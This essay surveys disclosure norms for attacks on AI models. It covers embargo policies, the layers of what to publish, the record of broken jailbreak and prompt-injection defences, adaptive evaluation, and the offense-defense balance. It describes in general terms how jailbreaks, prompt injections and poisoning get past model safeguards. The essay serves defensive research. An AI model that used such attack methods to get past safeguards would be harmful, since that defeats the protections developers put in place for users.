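# Disclosure norms in adversarial-robustness research: aggregate reporting, evaluation protocols and defences published with attacks

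## What is an attack on an AI model, and what does it mean to disclose one?

Adversarial-robustness research is the study of how AI models behave when someone tries to make them fail. A researcher who finds a way to make a model fail has to decide how much of it to publish, when, and whether to tell the model's developer first. Disclosure norms are the conventions that guide those decisions. The field took most of these norms from software security, where people have argued over the same decisions for decades, but they only partly fit AI models.

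Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a common vocabulary of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a stop sign that a car's vision system takes for a speed-limit sign. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against harmful answers. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the training examples so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In training data extraction, the attacker prompts a model into reproducing material from its training set, which may include private records.

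A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The attacker might want to disable a system, force wrong outputs, obtain private information or get help that the developer has tried to block. Some attackers can only send queries, while others control part of the training data. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and uses the same interface as any other user. Black-box attacks are more practical, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case. They also study the worst case with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence under test.

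Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which it achieves its stated goal. The two rates can differ greatly. For example, if a researcher tries a jailbreak five times on each of 200 harmful requests, it might work at least once on 120 of the requests and succeed in 250 of the 1,000 attempts. The success rate would then be 60 percent per request but 25 percent per attempt. The judge that decides what counts as a success may be a person, a program or another model.

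### Five layers of disclosure

The same invented jailbreak can show how much or how little a publication may reveal. Suppose the researcher has found that a company's hosted chatbot refuses dangerous requests less reliably in languages that were rare in its safety training.

She might publish only that the weakness exists, perhaps with the 60 percent figure. Businesses that have built products on the chatbot then know not to rely on its refusals, while an attacker learns little more than that a search would succeed. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has published at this level of detail since July 2025. It started because, as Willis (2025) described, the makers of dependent products are slow to pass on a fix after the vendor finishes it. The team now names the vendor and the product within a week of reporting a flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting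 Transparency* shows that Apple received a report about its macOS frameworks on October 30, 2026 and has until January 28, 2027 to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) argued that such announcements don't materially help attackers, since all sufficiently complex software has flaws. That probably holds for chatbots too, though a hint about a chatbot takes less effort to follow up because anyone can probe one by typing.

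At the second layer she adds the general mechanism, here the rare languages. Other developers can then check their own models for the same gap, and researchers can look for its cause, but a skilled attacker also knows where to start searching. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against chat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, stopped at this layer in public. It named the broad kinds of framing that had worked, all of them already in the literature, and withheld the exact prompts, which researchers could request if they wanted to replicate the work.

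The third layer is the algorithm or code, such as a script that automatically produces and tests new versions of the attack. This is more useful to the developer than any list of prompts, because she can rerun the script after each fix to see whether the fix holds. It is also more useful to an attacker, who can use it to make new prompts when the developer blocks the old ones.

Working inputs come next, in this case the prompts behind the 250 successes. With these, the developer can confirm the flaw in minutes, block the exact wording and use the prompts as training examples for a better safeguard, but an attacker no longer needs any skill. The comparison with software becomes weaker here. Project Zero defends publishing proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, by arguing that it is almost never ready to use in an attack. The team usually discloses one link in a chain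 of exploits and an attacker has to build the rest, whereas a working jailbreak prompt is already complete.

The last item is the harmful outputs, the chatbot's actual answers. Publishing them lets other researchers check the judge's verdicts, which matters because an answer can sound compliant and still be too vague or too wrong to help anyone. But it also gives attackers the content they wanted without their having to attack the chatbot, and fixing the chatbot later doesn't undo that.

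A researcher can give different layers to different people. She might send all five to the developer, offer the prompts to other researchers on request and tell the public about the mechanism. How well this works depends on how hard it is to work out the next layer from the one disclosed, and in software that has always been easier than vendors hoped. Attackers study a patch to learn what it repairs, and Google Project Zero found that they quickly work out the full details even when the vendor and researcher keep quiet. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* suggests that AI tools have now made this step very fast. Publishing the mechanism and holding back the code still delays attackers, though probably by less each year.

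### The options software security hands down

The other half of the decision is timing. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the companies that have to fix them, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the main positions in the dispute over timing. Under non-disclosure, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private, sometimes because a contract requires it, and some vendors like this. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working exploit, and gives the vendor a day's warning at most. Its supporters hold that users have a right to know what is wrong with the products they rely on, and that nothing else makes vendors act.

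Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing at once and never publishing. The finder tells the vendor about the problem, and they agree on a date to publish together, usually without the details that would make an attack easy. The period of secrecy before that date is called the embargo. If they cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish everything anyway, so the vendor gets time to prepare a fix but cannot keep the problem secret indefinitely. CERT/CC prefers this arrangement because publishing at once exposes users before they have any protection, and never publishing leaves them unaware of a risk they already face.

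CERT/CC (2000) limited embargoes to 45 days, whether or not a fix was available, with exceptions for flaws that attackers were already exploiting or that were unusually hard to repair. One critic told Government Technology that this helped attackers, who did not need 45 days, but conceded that the center would draw complaints whatever it did. The limit still stands, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives practical reasons for it. Large organisations already struggle to meet 45 days, and finders who see no prospect of publication tend to publish on their own to put pressure on the vendor.

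The 90-day limit that people now treat as customary comes from Google's Project Zero. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. So the team set a fixed deadline and kept to it. By early 2015 it had published unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, and after the resulting controversy it added a 14-day grace period, as recounted in MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). The current terms are in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. If a vendor ships a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details, so a fix on day 47 means publication on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline and has no fix coming within the grace period, the team publishes the details on day 90. If attackers are already using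 the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. By July 2025 the team had set a deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix, which is good evidence that deadlines get software vendors to fix flaws, at least when Google sets them.

The custom is shifting even for software. An embargo helps only while nobody else finds the flaw, and AI tools find flaws quickly. The Decoder reported that in 2026 a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo with the makers of the main Linux distributions, but other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes the open-source maintainer Willy Tarreau, who had predicted "the death of embargoes" and now ships his fixes without the details that would reveal the flaw. In July 2026, US, Japanese, Dutch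 and British security agencies cautioned in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk and that embargoes with many participants tend to leak. Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline, but Anthropic has shortened its own for software flaws that its models find and that it reports from January 1, 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

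### Why model flaws fit the scheme badly

All of this assumes a vendor who can fix the flaw. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw that had no such vendor. An attacker who can influence the inputs to any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, can make it give wrong answers. CERT/CC notified nobody because there was no particular product to name. The best defence it could offer was training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection. CERT/CC later asked, half-jokingly, whether it should have contacted the inventors of gradient descent. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, then examined what would happen if such flaws got entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

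*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the early general statement of the problem. Its first point was that programmers can often repair software with a small local change, but a model's behaviour comes from its data, so there may be no single mistake to correct and fixing the model may mean retraining it. When OpenAI found a bug in the training data of GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, it decided that the problem did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. A fix may also reduce the model's performance. The winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers cut accuracy from 79 to 62 percent and needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attackers could still fool the hardened model more than half the time. A defence against one attack sometimes makes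 another attack easier.

From this Lohn and Hoffman concluded that many models would stay in use with flaws that their vendors knew about and could not or would not fix. They also expected flaws to become specific to each user as models adapted to a particular voice or face, so one patch would no longer work for everyone. They judged published attacks on models to be brittle and of little practical use to criminals. They therefore advised that disclosures should be written for users as well as vendors, and should prioritise ways of reducing the risk over patches. They also recommended including working exploits more often than in software disclosures, because users would need them to test their own systems.

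Later writers added a more basic difficulty, deciding whether there is a flaw at all. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, gave the example of a person who confuses a face-recognition system by wearing sunglasses, which may or may not count as an attack. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, observed that everybody expects models to make some mistakes, so one bad answer proves little and a report has to show a pattern. Hosted models also change without notice, and outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it.

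The 2022 account's claim about retraining is most out of date where the developer hosts the model. A developer can now place a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, in front of the main model, and can add or retrain it within weeks, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. This leaves the main model unchanged. In Lohn and Hoffman's terms it is a mitigation and not a patch, so they correctly predicted the form fixes would take. They were less accurate in expecting the burden to move from vendors to users, since a company that hosts its own model can protect every customer at once. The loss of accuracy also takes a different form now, because a stricter classifier rejects more harmless requests. The fixes are still partial. Vassilev and colleagues found that defences remain mostly empirical, with no proofs behind them, and may fail against the next new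 technique.

The prediction that flaws would become specific to each user has held up less well, at least for chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. This is also evidence against the idea that published attacks are too brittle to matter. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, an embargo of 50 days for most of them and 17 for X. It reported that various vendors had changed their services in response. But the notice includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture, so readers can't tell which services became safer. Most finders would not have reached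 so many companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* cites an adviser on a new reporting platform who says that reports often go to a single vendor.

The pessimism of 2022 is most justified for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall or repair the copies that people already have, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the safety classifier. The closest parallel in software is a product that its maker no longer supports. Lohn and Hoffman cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit Britain's National Health Service hard because the service still relied on old Windows XP machines for which no patch was available. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model gives the businesses that run it some time to add their own protections, but an attacker's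 copy will still have the flaw when the embargo ends.

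## Why does the field want stronger attacks published?

In software security, a published exploit is mainly a danger to manage, but researchers who defend AI models also depend on published attacks. Attacking a defence is usually the only way to find out whether it works. If the published attacks are weak, almost any defence passes, and people rely on protection they don't have.

An image classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right whatever change an attacker makes, within stated limits. Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers run a few attacks and count the images that survive all of them. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and running another attack can lower it but not raise it. Suppose a classifier gets all 1,000 test images right before any attack, and two attacks each fool it on 300 of them. Testing with either attack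 alone gives a robust accuracy of 70 percent. If the two attacks fool entirely different images, running both gives 40 percent, and a third attack might bring it to zero.

Random testing can't replace an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker searches for that failure. A mathematical proof would be better evidence, because it establishes a minimum level of robustness, while testing can only establish a maximum. But the proofs available in 2019 covered only particular test images and fairly small changes to them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, expect proofs to be even harder for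 language models, which are much larger and have to handle the complexity of human language.

### The record of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers had argued but not proved that these defences withstood white-box attackers. Six failed completely, with accuracy under attack falling to between 0 and 9 percent, and a seventh failed partly, with accuracy falling to 55 percent. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

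The two defences that held up both trained the model on adversarial examples. One kept 47 percent accuracy. The other's designers had claimed only 16 percent, and the re-test gave 15. Athalye and colleagues attributed that modest claim to the designers' own use of a strong attack.

Testing habits then improved a great deal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but a third had by 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, the researchers got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, which came from three top conferences. Most of the defences added no robustness, though a few kept some. The researchers had chosen the thirteen to cover different ideas, and they reported on every one.

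Researchers lost much of this discipline when they moved on to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. Even the most resistant filter let through 71 percent of attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring system.

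Six examples show how large the drops can be. A good defence keeps accuracy high for image models and the attack success rate low for language models.

| Defence | Re-tested by | Measure | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | 46% | 9% |
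| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | Attack success rate | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues | Attack success rate | As low as 1% | Above 95% |

The thermometer encoding in the first row made the model easier to attack, since adversarial training alone left it with about 50 percent accuracy. Anyone who believed the weaker test would have chosen the less robust model.

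Across the three studies, 32 of 34 defences failed wholly or in part. The defences were not chosen at random, but it is hard to attribute so many failures to easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, no deployed system relied on the defences they broke, whereas the twelve defences tested in 2025 included Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. False confidence in such a product affects its customers, so there is more reason to expose it, but exposing it carelessly would also do more harm.

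Some newer defences may do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers one that restricts the actions an AI agent can take, instead of relying on the model to recognise a bad instruction. Attack success stayed low, falling from 4.2 to 2.6 percent when the attack was adaptive. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three repetitions. It also calls for a second look by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, because an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one may just be weak.

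### How to test a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is the founding text for the rules that grew out of the early failures. Designers must first state a threat model, because otherwise their claim can't be refuted. They must also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. An example of a proper claim, from Athalye and colleagues, is 90 percent accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. Anyone can try to refute that claim with an attack that stays within the stated limits.

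Designers limit how far an attacker may alter the input, but not how long the attacker may compute. Athalye and colleagues see no difference in robustness between a defence that takes one second to break and one that takes ten. Testers therefore keep adding computation until the results stop changing. For one of the thirteen defences tested in 2020, longer and better-tuned runs of an ordinary attack cut accuracy from 48 percent to 7 percent.

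Researchers have mostly dropped the first limit for language models, and usually let the attacker write any text at all. They disagree about the second, the limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty, and they don't call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Schwinn and colleagues would include the attacker's costs in the threat model, because real attackers have to pay them. This choice can determine whether a defence is judged secure. For example, one well-known automated attack needs 256,000 queries to produce a short addition to a single prompt. A company would probably notice that many queries to its hosted chatbot, but nobody would notice them on a private copy of an open-weight model.

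The third step is the adaptive attack, which Carlini and colleagues call the most important part of any paper on a defence. The designers have to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running existing attacks on their default settings isn't enough, because their creators tuned them against earlier defences. Nasr and colleagues found that many language-model researchers did only this or reused lists of old jailbreaks, and judged the state of adaptive testing to be worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade before. They also want the tests to include human attackers. In one competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

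A standard suite of attacks serves as a minimum test for defences. For image classifiers, this is AutoAttack, a package of automated attacks from 2020. A defence that fails needs no further testing, while one that passes warrants a more careful attack. Language models had no equivalent by mid-2026, according to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). A suitable attack would have to be efficient, need only ordinary queries and work against any combination of defences, and no earlier method met all three requirements.

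Designers release a defence's code, the trained model and a simple script to run it, because re-testers otherwise spend most of their time rebuilding it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the nine defences of 2018 than testing them, and only four came with complete public code. By 2020 the designers of all thirteen defences under test either published their code or supplied it on request. Nasr and colleagues now also ask for an easy way for people to type prompts into the defended model and see its responses.

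A paper can follow the 2019 evaluation checklist and still test its defence poorly. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist item by item, and answers one item with just "We reported". Carlini and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the first item an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly, and by warning that a useless defence could satisfy every item. Still, the central idea of adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence, has taken hold again. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats it as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the paper identifies the one defence that was not tested this way for lack of resources.

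### Open and hidden test suites

Researchers who want to compare results also need the same test requests and the same way of judging answers. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides both, and nearly all of it is public. It has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, which show whether a model refuses too much. A public archive holds the jailbreak prompts, the models' responses and the verdicts. Chao and colleagues knew that others had withheld such material for fear of misuse, but they published it because many earlier results were impossible to reproduce without the prompts, and because defenders could use the prompts as training data. Within two months, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using parts of the suite.

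The archive includes the responses, so other people can also judge them again. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of human experts on 300 examples. A rule-based judge agreed with the experts 56 percent of the time, and the best model agreed 90.7 percent of the time. If a researcher used the weaker judge, someone else can correct the success rate later, but only if the responses were archived along with it.

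Apart from the risk of misuse, an open suite becomes a less reliable test over time. Developers can train on the published prompts or block them, and their models will then pass without being much more robust. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks made for undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst case, and they left attack methods unstandardised so that people could tailor an attack to each defence.

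MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, instead hides some of the prompts in its test for general-purpose chatbots. The test, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard and awards grades from Poor to Excellent. It has a practice set of prompts as well as the hidden set. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test and keeps the prompts away from attackers. But a researcher who doubts a grade can't rerun the hidden prompts or check whether they were hard enough to justify an Excellent.

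Hiding the prompts doesn't make the test adaptive either. The first version of AILuminate sends one prompt and judges one answer, while a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. A good grade can help a business choose between chatbots, but it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Ghosh and colleagues themselves say that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

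### Can a protocol replace an attack?

Evaluation protocols give attackers very little help, and there is some evidence that researchers could publish them while keeping their attacks private. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined with well-known tools, and they blamed the designers' testing, not a shortage of techniques. Nasr and colleagues also used existing ideas, adapting them carefully and running them at a larger scale. If the designers had tested properly, they would have found many of these failures before publication, and nobody would have needed to publish another attack.

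Most designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had tried adaptive attacks, but their defences still failed. Often they had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier attack papers were partly responsible, because these usually showed only the final, successful attack and left out how the researchers had found it and what else they had tried. So they described their whole process for each defence, starting with their first reading of the paper. If they are right, researchers need to publish more about their attacks than they used to, and publishing only an evaluation protocol would be a step backwards.

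Fixed tests also have a weakness that better drafting won't fix. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. AutoAttack, for example, had covered four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, distinguishes two kinds of test. Held-out attacks, which the designers have not seen, show whether a defence generalises across a declared range of attacks. A fresh adaptive attack shows whether it has done more than suppress particular attacks. A hidden test suite can provide the first kind of test, but the second requires somebody to keep inventing attacks.

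None of this requires working prompts to be public. The attack code is more useful than old prompts to someone testing a new defence or a developer checking a fix. Old prompts mainly supply static tests, which have often misled people. The best scientific use of the prompts is to let others verify a result, which researchers can arrange privately. Tramèr and colleagues made their code public, but they offered the adversarial examples directly to the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve replied and confirmed the findings.

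Nasr and colleagues published their methods too. They accepted that someone could misuse the attack, but thought it more dangerous to let people keep deploying defences that only appear robust. That is a good argument for releasing the findings, and a fairly good one for releasing the method. They also printed samples of successful attack text, some of them cut short, and the argument is much weaker for those.

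### Harder problems and simpler tests

Researchers can learn from a stronger attack only if they can agree that it succeeded and can repeat it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have made both much more difficult, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Judging whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer is harder than checking whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, because harmfulness has no formal definition and people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

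Researchers therefore use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but its judgements can be wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A strong attack may fool the judge as well as the target, and so be recorded as a failure. And if a defence filters its answers with the same model that later judges them, it will get a perfect score even when harmful answers pass the filter.

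Finding the worst case has become harder too. With image classifiers, a program could calculate how to adjust each pixel to do the most damage. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found the best attacks by hand. Designers could no longer rely on a program to expose a weak defence.

Rando and colleagues agree that a developer's unannounced fixes to a hosted model protect users, but they object, as Cattell and colleagues did, that outsiders can no longer reproduce the result or tell whether the model has become more robust or only blocks one attack. Coordinated disclosure makes this problem almost unavoidable, so a conscientious researcher may end up publishing a success rate that nobody can check. Schwinn and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers give researchers access to frozen versions of their models for a guaranteed period.

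One proposal is to break the problem into parts that people can measure. A test might cover a single behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as using slurs, instead of every kind of harm. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives one particular input, and researchers could see whether their attacks get the key out. They would know in advance that a successful input exists, and they wouldn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had worked.

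This would also make disclosure easier, because the key is worthless and researchers could publish every prompt and output. The code would remain a concern, since someone could use it for a dangerous request instead. Schwinn and colleagues nevertheless want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no open-source implementation, to make results comparable. This would increase the pressure to release code.

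Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that simple tests may have little to do with real attacks. Image defences that did well against tiny pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or the weather changed. People have got past the safeguards of leading language models just by rewording requests, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. In response, Rando and colleagues think a paper should make clear whether it is about a real security problem or about scientific understanding, and that readers should judge it accordingly. The same distinction would help with disclosure, because a study of a withheld key can be completely open from the start, while a jailbreak that works on a popular chatbot should go to the developer first.

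Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test language-model defences because of the cost. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still hold for university groups working alone. Those groups have the most to gain from published attack code, since many could not afford to develop a strong attack themselves.

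## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing an attack makes it available both to university groups that lack the resources to develop their own and to criminals. Most people in software security accept that risk and favour disclosure after a delay, because they think it helps defenders more in the end. AI researchers often repeat this conclusion without checking whether the reasons for it apply to AI.

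Published research can make misuse easier, and it can also help people protect themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain that the larger effect differs between scientific fields, and they set out the factors that decide it. Their examples are about people misusing AI, for instance to write fake text or imitate voices, but the same factors apply to attacks on AI models.

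### What tips the balance

Publishing an attack does little to help attackers who would have discovered it themselves or heard about it from each other, or who can't understand and apply what they read. A method that takes a specialist a month to implement is useless to most criminals. Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the research but could not have done it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone.

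The best argument for restraint is that publishing a working prompt lets far more people carry out an attack than describing the mechanism does. This argument applies mainly to prompts and easy-to-use tools, so a researcher can accept it and still publish the finding.

Defenders may also know about the problem already. If they don't, publication warns them and can bring in more people to look for a solution. But it only protects anyone if a good solution exists and somebody can get it to everyone at risk at an acceptable cost.

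When a software flaw is published, the vendor can usually correct the code and send out an update. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume a similar fix will be available. For example, criminals who use a voice-imitating program to phone people and pose as their relatives exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which no company can fix with an update. Detection software would help a little, but it would miss some calls and most people wouldn't have it. Shevlane and Dafoe don't conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good. They advise AI researchers to learn from several neighbouring fields and then write rules that suit their own.

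Attacks on models fall somewhere between the software flaw and the fake voice, and it matters a great deal who runs the model.

| Factor | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often, and AI tools make it easier | Often, by typing and seeing what happens | Often, and nobody can see them trying |
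| Can they use what they read? | Usually after more work | At once, if it includes a working prompt | At once, if it includes a working prompt |
| Who can work on a fix? | The vendor, and outsiders if the code is open | Mainly the developer | Anybody |
| Does a good fix exist? | Usually | In part | In part |
| Who gets the fix? | Users who install the update | Every user, as soon as the developer changes the service | Only people who choose to install it |

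A hosted chatbot does better than ordinary software in the last row of the table and worse in the row above it. With an open-weight model, an attacker can decline to install the fix, but a published jailbreak may still give him little that he needs, because he can often retrain his private copy to stop refusing. The greater danger is that the same prompt also works on hosted models. The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC reported in 2025 worked on several companies' services.

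### How long would the secret last?

People who favour release often argue that attackers may already know of the attack, and in software they often do know of flaws early. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, start before the patch is released, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* calls routine. However, the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few exploited long before their patches can pull it below zero.

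How much publishing a new jailbreak helps attackers depends on how soon someone else would find it. Suppose other people find it at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of r per month. The chance that none of them has found it after T months is then exp(−rT). With a three-month embargo, roughly Project Zero's 90 days, that chance is 55 percent if r is 0.2 and 5 percent if r is 1. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

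In the same model, an embargo of T months keeps an attack secret for (1 − exp(−rT))/r months on average. A three-month embargo gives about 2.3 months of secrecy at the lower rate and just under one month at the higher. Doubling the embargo to six months adds more than five weeks at the lower rate, but only about a day and a half at the higher. So when rediscovery is fast, giving a developer more time hardly protects anyone. The rediscovery rate r is probably rising, because AI agents now find new attack algorithms, and in *Claudini* (2026) two agents built on different companies' models independently arrived at the same idea.

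The model leaves out a good deal:

- Someone may know on the first day. If there is a 30 percent chance of that, the 55 percent falls to 38.
- Most people who rediscover an attack may be harmless. If r is 1 but only one finder in ten would misuse the attack, the chance that no such person has it after three months is 74 percent, not 5.
- The rate is unlikely to stay constant. It may jump when a new model comes out and thousands of people start testing it, or when the researcher announces that she has found something.
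- Attackers can also get the secret from a leak, or work it out from the fix.

These omissions bias the result in different directions, and the second is large enough to change the decision. It also weakens the argument that attackers already know the attack. Anyone who can rediscover an attack is, almost by definition, skilled enough to be above the Goldilocks zone, but unskilled attackers still need somebody to give them the prompt. A high r is therefore a good reason to keep embargoes short and fix vulnerabilities quickly, but a poor reason to publish working prompts.

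### Does publicity get flaws fixed?

Another argument for releasing attack prompts is that secrecy gives people false confidence in defences, and the long record of broken defences supports this argument. But publishing the attack success rate and a believable account of the test is enough to dispel that confidence without releasing the prompts.

Publishing a flaw may also make vendors patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how long vendors took to patch public and undisclosed flaws. Once a flaw was public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster when the disclosure came from CERT/CC, so the source of the disclosure seems to matter.

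This result depends on how one analyses the data. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data the same researchers had released on patching times for flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the raw curves didn't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. One possible reason is that finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first, which would make private disclosure look faster even if publicity did speed up patches. The 2010 analysis accounted for severity, so it deserves more weight than the raw curves, but it still covers software from more than twenty years ago.

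Pressure may work less well on AI developers. A company can respond to an embarrassing jailbreak by blocking the published wording, which ends the bad publicity without fixing the weakness. Researchers can also apply pressure without publishing everything. Project Zero has rarely had to publish an unfixed flaw, because vendors believe that it will. A researcher who sets a date and promises to publish the success rate and the general mechanism can probably get much of the same effect without releasing any prompts.

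### What attackers do after publication

The case for restraint rests partly on the claim that attackers move faster than defenders. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attackers' behaviour using honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic to them is suspicious. They recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for the signatures of attacks on 328 software flaws picked at random from a public database.

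The study estimated the effect of publication by comparing how the number of attacks changed from one period to the next for two groups of flaws: those that were public but unpatched, and those that were still secret. It reported that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but the table behind this figure contains a sign error. Attacks on the published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two weeks in January 2003, and the table records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about 0.25. A regression in the same paper, which allows for lasting differences between flaws, estimates the effect at 0.11.

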